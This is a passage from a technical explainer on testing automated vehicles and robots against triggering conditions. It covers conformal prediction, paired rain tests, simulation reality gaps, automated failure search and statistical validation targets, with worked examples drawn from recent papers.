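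A threshold can fail even when the uncertainty gets better at separating wrong detections from correct ones. The AUROC of the spatial uncertainty rose from 0.749 for the nuScenes detector to 0.905 for the KITTI detector. But the uncertainty values were generally lower on KITTI, so the nuScenes threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong detections there, compared with 8% on nuScenes. The failures came with a lower AUROC only for moves from near to far distance.

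A verdict of "applicable" can also be misleading. A threshold that discards nearly every detection meets the target, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. At the 1% limit, the transferred thresholds that passed kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen for the same condition did little better, with a median of at most 33%, so these detectors could meet this limit only by discarding most real cars. Patel and Jung therefore recommend also setting a minimum share of real cars that must reach the planner.

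How firm these results are depends on whether each frame or each recording counts as an independent observation. When each frame was counted, 168 of the 240 verdicts were decisive, meaning either applicable or not applicable. But nuScenes frames are half a second apart and often show the same cars from nearly the same position. When Patel and Jung counted each recording once, only five of the 240 verdicts were decisive. All five were "applicable" at the 10% limit, which they had set for exploration and not as a real target. The 150 nuScenes recordings used for validation were too few to test a 1% limit. The rain result also rests on only 24 rainy recordings, which differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. This result is a good reason to test a threshold again in rain, but it doesn't prove that rain caused the increase.

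### High confidence in front of a braking car

A detector can be confident, and correct, that an object is a car while the car does something dangerous. *Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations* (Huang, You and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated delivery robot on a road, comparing two ways of deciding when the robot should call a vision-language model to choose a strategy, such as yielding or overtaking. An existing method calls the model when the detector cannot confidently identify something. The paper's semantic trigger uses a smaller vision-language model to check the last three images for unusual behaviour, up to three times a second.

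The 110 m route contained an unknown stationary obstacle and a car ahead of the robot that drove normally and then braked abruptly to a standstill. In the run that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, both methods reacted to the obstacle, but only the semantic trigger reacted to the braking car. With the semantic trigger, the robot changed lanes. With the other method, confidence stayed high because the detector still recognised the car, and the robot got stuck after the ordinary controller braked it to a standstill.

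The semantic trigger succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the confidence-based one in 12 of 20. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. A trial counted as a failure if the robot either collided or got stuck, so the confidence-based trigger's eight failures may not all have been crashes. Huang and colleagues added the braking car specifically to expose the weakness of confidence-based triggering, so the experiment shows that the weakness exists but not how often it matters in traffic.

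After the semantic trigger fires, the larger model takes about 1.7 seconds to choose a strategy. The robot averaged about 3 m/s and covered roughly 5 m in that time, but a car at 15 m/s would cover 25 m. The ordinary controller still has to prevent a collision during this delay.

Teams often look for triggering conditions by reviewing recordings with low confidence, but they would have missed the braking car that way. They should also review recordings in which confidence was high but the vehicle braked hard or came close to a collision.

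### Deciding when to ask for help

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set a threshold that limits how often a model's list of plausible answers leaves out the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask a person. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a score.
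2. People mark the correct option in 400 example situations.
3. The researchers sort the scores of the correct options from highest to lowest. For N examples and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the score at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, this is position 341.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If one remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

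Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, the robot asks which to use. If they score 0.85 and 0.05, it uses the plastic bowl. In practice, Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly lower, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.

The scores do not have to be calibrated. A worse model leaves more options on the list, so the robot asks for help more often. The target was a correct plan in 85% of kitchen scenarios. The robot reached 87% with both PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 67% of scenarios with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

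The 85% target covers the choice of plan but not the robot's movements, so with PaLM-2L the real robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Without any help, it completed 51%. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes every relevant object and that the person answers correctly.

The error rate is an average over all situations. If 5% of them involve a metal bowl, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet a 15% limit. If the model scores the metal bowl at 0.9 and the plastic one at 0.05, only the metal bowl remains on the list, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking for help. Dangerous situations therefore need their own examples and a stricter limit, or a fixed rule that does not depend on the score.

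Sometimes the instruction is clear but the robot cannot carry it out. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the system predicts the outcomes of several possible movements and describes them in text, and a vision-language model chooses among them or answers "none of the above". Conformal prediction then narrows the options. If one movement remains, the robot makes it, and if several remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements. The paper reports a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over methods that simply accept the model's choice.

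*CPNav* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes using the same technique to produce a list of labels for a detected object. For a person pushing a bicycle, the list might contain both "pedestrian" and "bicycle", so the planner could prepare for either kind of movement.

### When conditions change

Conformal prediction assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the examples used to calibrate it. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails, using a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two others in a two-lane corridor. The vehicle predicted the others' paths and added a safety margin, which conformal prediction had set to contain the true paths 90% of the time.

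The researchers then made the other vehicles slightly faster and changed where they were heading. The fixed margins no longer contained the true paths often enough. Safety violations were frequent when the vehicle planned its whole route at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where the margins were too small, so a test that counted only collisions could have missed that the guarantee no longer held.

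Rahaman and colleagues restored the 90% level by measuring how fast the other vehicles moved sideways, generating synthetic examples to match, and widening the margin further to allow for errors in those examples. The extra width depends on how much conditions have changed, which they estimate using at least some data from the new conditions or similar ones. The method can therefore handle a change that someone expected and can measure, such as denser traffic, but it adds no extra margin for a triggering condition that nobody has thought of.

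A guarantee can also fail when no single situation has become harder. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that a change in how often each type of failure occurs can be enough to cause this. Suppose a robot makes errors in 2% of daytime tasks and 30% of night-time tasks. If a tenth of its tasks are at night, the overall error rate is 4.8%, just within a 5% limit. If a customer uses it so that half the tasks are at night, the rate is 16%.

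### Confidence in vision-language-action models

A model's confidence in a robot's next movement can become misleading as a task goes on. Zollo and Zemel tested four vision-language-action models on simulated tasks. In the two models they followed over time, calibration improved after the start, when the robot had seen more of the scene, then got worse. For OpenVLA, it was usually best about halfway through. After a failure the robot cannot undo, such as knocking over a bottle, the model may still be confident about its next movement even though the task can no longer succeed.

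In one run, the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Its confidence dropped sharply before it touched the bottle, which it later knocked over. A rule that stopped the arm when confidence was low near an object might have prevented this, but it would also have interrupted a successful run.

Zollo and Zemel also tried two corrections. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. Recalibrating each part of the movement separately worked better than one correction for the whole, by almost 20% in some cases. All the tests used tasks similar to the training data, so they don't show whether the corrections would work under a new triggering condition.

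Keller and colleagues tested SmolVLA, a small model, on unfamiliar tasks. Their distance score ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as disagreement between two separately trained models did (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.75). But counting the training demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82, so both scores may mainly have identified tasks with few demonstrations. Within a task, the best score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of only 0.61. This is partly due to chance, since 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position.

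The scores were more useful when the researchers altered the inputs. In one test, they swapped in an instruction from another task that named objects missing from the scene. The image and the instruction were each familiar, so scores based on only one of them were no better than guessing. Scores for the whole model detected the mismatch with an AUROC of 0.93 to 1.00. A monitor based on whole-model scores might therefore stop a robot like those Jang and colleagues retrained, which still started moving every time an instruction named a missing object.

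However, unfamiliar inputs were not always harmful. Among the alterations that the best score detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others led to complete failure. Changes to the scene that the score detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points.

Handing over a task when confidence is low does not always improve the outcome. Keller and colleagues let a second model, trained on altered inputs, take over some of the tasks. When the camera on the robot's wrist was blacked out, the second model succeeded in 50% of runs and the first in none. When the target object was mostly hidden, the second model did 9 percentage points worse than the first. Testers should therefore check that the person or system taking over does better under a given condition before low confidence is used to trigger a handover in that condition.

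## Testing whether a condition causes unsafe behaviour

One potential condition in the example catalogue is a partly hidden car, 60 to 80 m ahead, in rain of 5 to 10 mm an hour. In recorded drives, the software sometimes discarded correct detections of such a car for two seconds or more. To confirm the entry, testers have to show that the rain causes the software to discard these detections and that this makes the vehicle brake too late.

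### From potential to confirmed

The procedure is much the same for any condition:

1. State the predicted error and behaviour. Here, the detector's score for a stopped car stays below the threshold for at least two seconds, and the vehicle brakes too late.
2. Fix the pass criterion before the first run, for example "stops at least 2 m short of the stopped car".
3. Run the same scene with and without the condition. Testers should wet the road in both runs, because a wet road lengthens the stopping distance even if the detector works perfectly. They should also vary which run comes first, in case the light changes during the day.
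4. Vary the strength. If failures become more common as the rain gets heavier, rain is a more plausible cause, and the results show where the entry's range should begin.
5. Test combinations. If the vehicle stops in time when the other car is fully visible, the entry needs both the rain and the partial cover.

Suppose testers do this on a track with sprinklers and a dummy car. They run 40 pairs, using a different speed and position for each pair. All the numbers are invented:

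| | Passes without rain | Fails without rain |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in rain | 25 | 1 |
| Fails in rain | 13 | 1 |

The vehicle fails 14 of 40 runs in rain (35%) and 2 of 40 without it (5%). McNemar's exact test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 26 pairs in which both runs had the same result. If rain made no difference, each of the other 14 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that at least 13 of the 14 failures would happen in rain is

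P = (14 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 15 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.0009

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.002, so chance is a poor explanation. The testers should still check the logs of the 13 runs. If the detector reported the stopped car throughout, the rain affected something else and the entry lists the wrong insufficiency.

The test does not show how often the vehicle will fail on the road. The 35% applies to a partly hidden, stopped car at the speeds and distances the testers chose, perhaps because they looked difficult. The rate on the road also depends on how often the vehicle meets such a car in such rain. A high p-value would not show that rain is harmless either, since a small sample can easily miss a real effect.

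After a repair, testers should repeat the same pairs, because an overall failure rate can hide the repair's effect. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) describes a robot controller with a defect that appears only when two motors approach their physical limits. Under random testing, the defective version and its successor had nearly identical overall failure rates, because the rates also included other failures.

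### Six means of testing

| Means | What it can reveal | What it costs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether a component makes errors on real sensor data under the condition | Little, once somebody has recorded and labelled the data | The recording doesn't respond to the planner, and rare conditions may be missing |
| Injected errors | How large or long an error must be to cause hazardous behaviour | Many short runs, usually in simulation | It doesn't show that any real condition produces the error |
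| Closed-loop simulation | The whole chain, including the planner's reactions, without risk to anyone | Seconds to minutes of computing per run, plus building the scene | Simulated sensors, vehicles and people may behave unlike real ones |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays and other problems on the vehicle's own computer | Special equipment, usually running in real time | The computer still receives simulated inputs |
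| Test track | The response of real sensors, tyres and brakes | Staff, preparation and a vehicle, for few runs | Dummies and sprinklers differ from people and rain, and the surroundings are simple |
| Public road | Real conditions, including ones nobody has thought of | Safety drivers, long waits for rare conditions and some risk to the public | Testers can rarely repeat a scene without the condition, and a safety driver may intervene before the outcome is clear |

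Recorded data and injected errors each test one part of the causal chain. For example, testers can use recordings to show that rain makes the detector lose a car for two seconds, then inject a two-second gap to show that it makes the vehicle brake too late. Together, these results are strong evidence that rain can cause late braking, provided that the injected gaps resemble the recorded ones in timing and length.

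How realistic a simulator must be depends on what is being tested. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, noted that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. They said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are among the things that are hard to reproduce. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of robot software testing, describes the common practice of using simulation during development and real-world tests for validation.

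### Why a replay cannot show what happens next

In closed-loop testing, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors detect next, which does not happen when a recording is replayed. Suppose a car approached a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s and braked at 3 m/s². Engineers replay the recording through new software, which misses the stopped vehicle for the first two seconds of braking. On a real road, a car running the new software would by then be 6 m closer to the stopped vehicle and moving 6 m/s faster than the recorded car. But the next recorded image still shows the view from the car that braked. The new software may detect the vehicle in that image and appear to recover, although a real car might already be unable to stop in time.

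Other road users can't react in a replay either. If the new planner brakes harder than the old one, the driver behind still moves as recorded. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash could therefore show when newer software would have begun to brake, but not everything that would have followed.

Reconstructing the scene in a simulator that can render new viewpoints allows closed-loop testing, but introduces a new source of error. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that a learned simulator may match a recording and still be wrong once the vehicle leaves the recorded path.

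### Searching for failures automatically

Testers can also let an algorithm look for dangerous scenes. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) searched for scenes in which an automated car gets too close to a crossing pedestrian. Three numbers described each scene: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross.

The algorithm begins with 20 scenes spread across the permitted ranges and simulates each one. It favours the scenes with the smallest safety margins, combines their parameter values, makes small random changes and repeats. The margin guides the search even before any run has failed, because a near miss at 1.5 m is more promising than a pass at 10 m. A separate rule defines failure, which here means coming within 1 m of the pedestrian while the car is moving. Three-hour searches in a detailed simulator found an average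 of 76 failures in 360 tests.

Such a search has no reason to prefer ordinary traffic. It may settle on a pedestrian who sprints into the road at an impossible speed, or exploit an error in the simulator's physics. Adaptive stress testing reduces this problem by taking probability into account. At each step of a run, an algorithm chooses disturbances, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed or a missed detection. Among the runs that end in failure, it looks for the one with the highest total of

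Σ log p(disturbance at each step)

Suppose a car would hit a pedestrian if the pedestrian suddenly sprinted, which has a probability of one in a million, or if the car missed four detections in a row. If each miss has a probability of 5% and misses are independent, the second path has a probability of one in 160,000, so the method ranks it higher. This ranking is only as reliable as the assumed probabilities. Real misses tend to persist, which would make the second path much more likely than calculated.

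Testers can also use generative models, which learn from recorded traffic or images and produce similar new scenes. Without steering, the models tend to produce scenes that were common in the recordings. When testers steer them towards scenes where the system under test fails, the models can produce unrealistic ones, such as a pedestrian who changes size between frames or a camera image that contradicts the lidar scan.

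Engineers should therefore review a generated scene before adding its condition to the catalogue. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers reviewed obstacle layouts generated by a search tool called Surrealist. Half found the layouts harder than their usual manual tests, and participants noted that the failures matched ones on real robots. An implausible scene can also be useful if a plausible one triggers the same weakness. After the sprinting pedestrian, for instance, testers might try a fast cyclist.

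When a search selects scenarios to expose failures, the share that fail does not directly estimate how often failures occur in operation, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note.

### Language models that write edge cases

In October 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* reported a search run by two language models on a laptop. The robot under test had learned to navigate through trial and error. It had to visit numbered tiles in the right order around a simulated circular room without hitting obstacles.

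The model Qwen3-Coder writes four layouts at a time from a description of the room, the robot and its requirements. A second model, Nemotron 3, criticises them, and Qwen3-Coder revises them. The robot then attempts each layout 50 times. If it succeeds 45 times or fewer, has more than 24 collisions or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the program requests similar layouts. Otherwise it requests different ones.

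The framework defines a triggering condition as a scenario in which the robot violates a safety requirement at any point during the run. This definition is easy to automate but broader than ISO's, because it covers the whole scenario instead of the specific condition responsible and requires no comparison run. An empty room would therefore count as a triggering condition if the robot sometimes failed in it.

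The researchers compared 512 layouts from the language models with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs in the random set with one to ten obstacles and 79.6% in the set with five to ten. It succeeded less often and collided more often in the language models' layouts. But those layouts usually had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum for each, while the random ones covered the whole range. Random layouts with ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison, because a robot with more tiles to visit has more chances to fail.

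By grouping the models' descriptions of the worst layouts, the researchers identified "dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point" as a triggering condition. Their results leave room for doubt:

| Layout | Described obstacles near the start | Collisions in 50 runs | Runs that timed out or reached a wrong tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | Dense | 144 | 7 |
| Revised cluster | Dense, but fewer than before | 89 | 22 |
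| Another layout | Reduced density | 6 | 14 |

Reducing the cluster was supposed to make the task easier. Collisions fell, but the robot failed to finish three times as often. The cluster may explain the collisions, while something else in the layout explains why the robot got stuck. A paired test could move the cluster away from the start and leave everything else in place. For now, the framework identifies candidate conditions with little effort, but they still need to be confirmed.

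### Crossing conditions with required behaviours

Searches concentrate on weak spots and may leave whole areas untested. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to choose scenes. It lists 21 behaviours that an automated vehicle needs, such as changing lanes, turning left across traffic and docking at a depot, and combines each with operating conditions in six layers, including the road, other road users and the weather. Each combination is a scenario family with its own pass criteria.

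One example is a lane change on a three-lane highway at night in rain, with a road friction coefficient of 0.6. An obstacle blocks the vehicle's lane, and another car is cutting into the lane the vehicle would move into, with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The criteria set a minimum time to collision, which Shinde and colleagues raise by an illustrative 20% for the rain and darkness. The criteria also limit sideways acceleration and require the vehicle to be near the centre of its new lane within three seconds of completing the change.

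If the usual minimum were two seconds, it would rise to 2.4 seconds, so the vehicle should not move over yet. The criteria would have to specify whether waiting behind the obstacle counts as a pass. Settling such questions for each family before testing is one of the method's main benefits.

However, a failure under a family of conditions doesn't show which condition caused it, so testers still have to remove the rain, the darkness and the low friction one at a time. Pairing conditions with 21 behaviours also multiplies an already large number of combinations. The proposal includes no test results, and Shinde and colleagues list transitions between behaviours as an open problem. For example, a vehicle might pass every lane-change and braking test but fail when it has to abandon a lane change and brake.

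### How well simulated failures reproduce

A simulator may miss a failure that happens in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce one that doesn't, which wastes engineers' time. There is little published evidence on either error. Only 34 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed report safety outcomes such as collisions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) likewise finds that researchers rarely measure whether robot-control software that passes a test in simulation also passes on the robot.

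Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matched tests with a small indoor vehicle. They compared reality with a full simulation, with a real vehicle receiving simulated sensor data, and with mixed reality, which inserts virtual objects into real sensor data. On an easy layout, all the methods agreed that the vehicle would not fail. The harder tests gave different results:

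| Driving system and test | Failures in reality | Simulation | Real vehicle, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, using a camera; obstacles on and after a turn | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Separate perception and planning, using lidar; same layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, using a camera; unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

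The same simulator was therefore wrong in both directions. To find out why the lidar-based system failed in reality, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs, so perception errors had caused the failures. These are small samples from a model car, but they suggest that testers should use real sensor data wherever they can when a condition affects perception.

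Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a camera-guided rover. They searched for patches of image noise that would make it leave its track, then tried 60 of the patterns on a real rover. Each pattern had two simulated runs, giving 120 comparisons:

| | Real rover failed | Real rover stayed on the track |
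|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 58 | 3 |
| Passed in simulation | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated rover failed, the real one also failed 95% of the time. The real rover failed in 72% of all the comparisons, so some of this agreement would be expected by chance. Simulated passes were much less reliable, because the real rover failed in 28 of those 59 cases (47%). The real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which probably explains some of these mismatches. Even so, a pass in this simulator would have been poor evidence that a pattern was safe.

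Overall agreement can hide such errors. Sorokin and colleagues compared fast, simple simulators with detailed ones and found that they agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. But both reported a failure in the same scenario only 1.7% of the time, so nearly all the agreement was on passes. In scenarios where another car cut in, searches in the fast simulator ran about 612 tests each and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests.

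To address this, they train a model that predicts when the two simulators will agree and use the fast one only in those cases. This approach found 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. It also missed some failures, as 20% of a sample of pedestrian tests that had passed in the fast simulator failed in the detailed one. The detailed simulator served as the reference throughout, so the study doesn't show how many of the failures would happen on a road.

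Robot researchers often ask instead whether a simulator ranks robots correctly. *Physical AI* (2026) describes SIMPLER, which copies the camera views, appearance and controls of real set-ups and compares success rates in simulation and reality. A simulator can rank robots correctly and still be a poor guide to danger. If two robots succeed in 90% and 80% of simulated tasks but 60% and 50% of real ones, the ranking is correct, but the simulated failure rates are less than half the real ones.

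### Signs of a bad test

In some tests, the condition is present but never reaches the component. The fast simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used give the driving software the true positions of obstacles. Adding fog to such a simulation cannot cause a missed detection, so a pass would not show that the software can detect obstacles in fog. Testers should log what the component receives and check that it differs between runs with and without the condition.

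A fallback may also hide the error. If an emergency layer stops a robot just before a collision, a test that counts only collisions records a pass. The same layer may fail when fog affects its sensor. The study of industrial robots therefore counted safety stops separately from runs in which the robot reached its goal. A robot may also report success when the task has failed. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined such cases in simulation. Data on the robot's movements revealed nearly all of them when the robot was passing a cube from one arm to the other, but detecting them all during peg insertion required camera images.

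Finally, testers may choose the pass criterion after they have the results. Suppose that in 9 of the 13 pairs where the vehicle failed only in rain, it stopped between 1 and 2 m short of the dummy car. Lowering the required distance from 2 m to 1 m would turn those nine failures into passes. That would leave four pairs where the vehicle failed only in rain and one where it failed only in the dry, and the p-value would rise from 0.002 to 0.38. A distance of 1 m may be a reasonable requirement, but the test record should show that the team chose it before the first run.

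## How much evidence is enough

A paired test can show that rain makes a vehicle brake too late. Before release, a team also has to estimate how often hazardous behaviour will occur across all conditions and decide how well its test results support that estimate.

### Adding up the risk

If the conditions don't overlap and together cover all of the vehicle's operation, the overall rate is a sum:

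overall rate = Σ (share of encounters with the condition) × (rate of hazardous errors under it)

The numbers below, for a car approaching stopped vehicles, are invented:

| Condition | Share of approaches | Hazardous errors under it | Errors per million approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.95 |
| Rain | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |
| Low sun behind the stopped vehicle | 0.1% | 1 in 200 | 5 |

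Low sun is the rarest condition but contributes more than three quarters of the total of 6.45. Halving the error rate in low sun would lower the total by 39%, compared with 7% for halving it in ordinary conditions.

An approach with both rain and low sun must count in only one row or get its own row. Triggers nobody has thought of are hidden in the other rows, mostly the ordinary one.

The sum also helps testers decide where to test. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares testing chosen scenarios with ordinary driving. Suppose testers divide their runs equally among 100 classes of scenario, and only one class contains a failure. If that class makes up 0.01% of traffic, it gets 100 times as many runs as it would in ordinary driving. If it makes up 10% of traffic, it gets a tenth as many. Finding more bugs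 also doesn't necessarily make a vehicle much safer. The paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

### Misperception patterns

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build such a sum for a perception component. A misperception pattern describes a sequence of errors, such as "the detector misses the car ahead in at least 14 frames". They pair each pattern with a scenario in which it could cause a crash, and multiply three factors:

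crash rate = (how often the scenario occurs) × (chance of the pattern in that scenario) × (chance of a crash given both)

The middle factor is then divided among conditions that affect only perception, such as weather. The component's total is the sum of the results for all the pairs, plus a term for crashes that no pair covers. Developers can treat this total as a risk budget, so a worse result for one scenario must be offset by a better one elsewhere.

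Their worked example is a lidar detector approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A crash requires at least 14 misses, because the tracker bridges nine and braking must then stop for five more frames. The longest approach has 55 frames. They expected more misses in crowded scenes, meaning those with more than ten objects within 40 m:

| Scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper limit at 99% confidence | Resulting limit on approaches with 14 or more misses |
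|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 485 |

When each kind of scene is weighted by how often it occurs, the limit is about one approach in 10,000. The detector missed slightly less often in crowded scenes, but they account for 89% of the limit because 67 crowded frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured rate, the overall limit would fall to about a ninth of its current value. The largest term in a risk sum may therefore reflect a lack of data rather than a dangerous condition, in which case more testing is needed.

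Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 m and count every occurrence of the pattern as a crash. This gives a limit of one crash per 5,000 km, which is far too high for a release. The true rate may be even higher, because they assume that misses within an approach are independent, whereas real misses tend to persist. If the detector missed one stopped car in 1,000 throughout the approach, the pattern would be at least ten times as common as their limit. They acknowledge that unusual cars need a separate calculation.

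### Counting encounters without a failure

Suppose a vehicle has met a condition many times and never failed. If its true failure rate were α, the chance of n independent encounters without a failure would be (1 − α)ⁿ. To exclude a rate of α or higher with an accepted chance of error δ, this must be no more than δ:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − α) is negative. With δ = 0.05, excluding a failure rate of 1% takes 299 encounters, and excluding 0.1% takes 2,995. For this δ, the number of encounters needed is approximately 3 ÷ α.

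A vehicle that fails in 1% of encounters would pass the test, by completing 299 encounters without a failure, about 5% of the time. This does not mean that a vehicle which passed has a 95% probability of a failure rate below 1%, since that probability also depends on what was known beforehand. The test also rejects many acceptable vehicles. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time.

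Testers can allow one failure if they plan 473 encounters from the start. They can't begin with 299 and extend the test to 473 after seeing one failure, because a vehicle with a 1% failure rate would then have two chances to pass and would pass 7.6% of the time.

If a vehicle meets a rare condition once in 10,000 km, 299 encounters take about 3 million km of ordinary driving. Testers can instead estimate separately how often the condition occurs and how often the vehicle fails when it does. Suppose traffic data show, with 97.5% confidence, that the condition occurs no more than 1.2 times per 10,000 km. A track test with 368 failure-free encounters would show, with the same confidence, that the vehicle fails in less than 1% of encounters. Multiplying the two limits gives at most 1.2 failures per million km, with at least 95% confidence, provided that the encounters on the track are as varied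 and difficult as those on the road.

Simulated encounters are cheaper still, but they count as evidence only if failures occur about as often in simulation as in reality. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) are not enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. A small real sample will usually contain no very rare failures, so its agreement with the simulator is little evidence that the simulator reproduces their rate.

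### Why frames are not encounters

At ten frames per second, 299 frames last about 30 seconds. They may all show the same pedestrian in the same coat under the same street lamp. If the coat causes the detector to fail, the recording provides only one piece of evidence about how coats affect it.

A common correction estimates how many independent observations a set of frames is worth:

effective number = total frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

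Here m is the number of frames per recording and ρ is the correlation between results from the same recording. With 100 recordings of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames provide only as much evidence as about 198 independent observations, too few to exclude a failure rate of 1%. When Patel and Jung counted recordings instead of frames in their lidar study, nearly all their decisive results became inconclusive. Separate recordings can also be correlated if they were made on the same street or in the same weather, so testers should spread encounters over places, days and people.

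### From acceptance criterion to validation target

An acceptance criterion states how much risk is tolerable. A validation target turns it into something a test can pass or fail, such as a distance to drive without a hazardous event. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain the step using ISO's example of an emergency braking system that brakes unnecessarily. The system should not do this more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the number of those collisions by the total distance people drive gives the accepted rate. If hazardous events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the target is

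distance without an event = −ln δ ÷ accepted rate per km

For an accepted rate of one failure per million km and δ = 0.05, the car must drive 3 million km without a failure. This is the same zero-failure bound, applied to distance instead of encounters. The test routes must also represent the conditions the car will meet in use.

ISO's example uses a confidence of only 67%. The formula gives a distance 4.2 times as long for a confidence of 99%. Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which would fit a starting confidence of 63%.

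The target is stricter than it needs to be, because most unnecessary braking causes no collision. Suppose another car is following closely in one out of ten unnecessary braking events, and its driver fails to stop in one out of ten of those. Only 1% of the events then cause a collision, so the acceptable rate of unnecessary braking is 100 times higher and the target drops to 30,000 km. But if the following driver fails to stop twice as often as assumed, the target should be 60,000 km.

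Betschinske and colleagues review ten ways to reduce test driving, including this one. Some of the others are:

| Method | How it could save driving | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the trigger and the response separately | A frequent trigger needs less driving to count | Any data from an older system still apply to the new one |
| Testing redundant channels separately | Each channel can have a weaker target | The channels don't fail for the same reason |
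| Using knowledge from earlier vehicles | The test starts with some evidence | The earlier vehicles behave similarly, even after software changes |
| Choosing difficult routes | Hazardous events occur more often per kilometre | Testers can correct for how rare those routes are in normal use |
| Extrapolating from near misses | Near misses are more common than collisions | The two follow the same statistical pattern |
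| Replaying recorded drives | One drive can test many software versions | The sensors and their positions haven't changed |

The correction for difficult routes multiplies each failure by how often its condition occurs in ordinary driving, divided by how often it occurs in the test. If low sun occurs in 0.1% of ordinary approaches but in half of the test approaches, each failure in low sun counts as 0.1% ÷ 50% = 0.002 failures. This weight is easy to calculate for one condition, but a real route differs from ordinary driving in many ways at once. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had calculated the saving for real test drives.

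The paper gives no overall figure for how much road testing the ten methods save. It concludes that each has substantial gaps and that none can fully replace road testing. The most useful methods seem to be those that study what happens before a hazardous event, because they also help engineers find its cause.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The risk sum needs a term for undiscovered conditions. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new type:

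chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations)

An observation's type would be new to the rest of the set only if that type had appeared just once. The share of observations whose type appeared once therefore indicates how often new types are still turning up.

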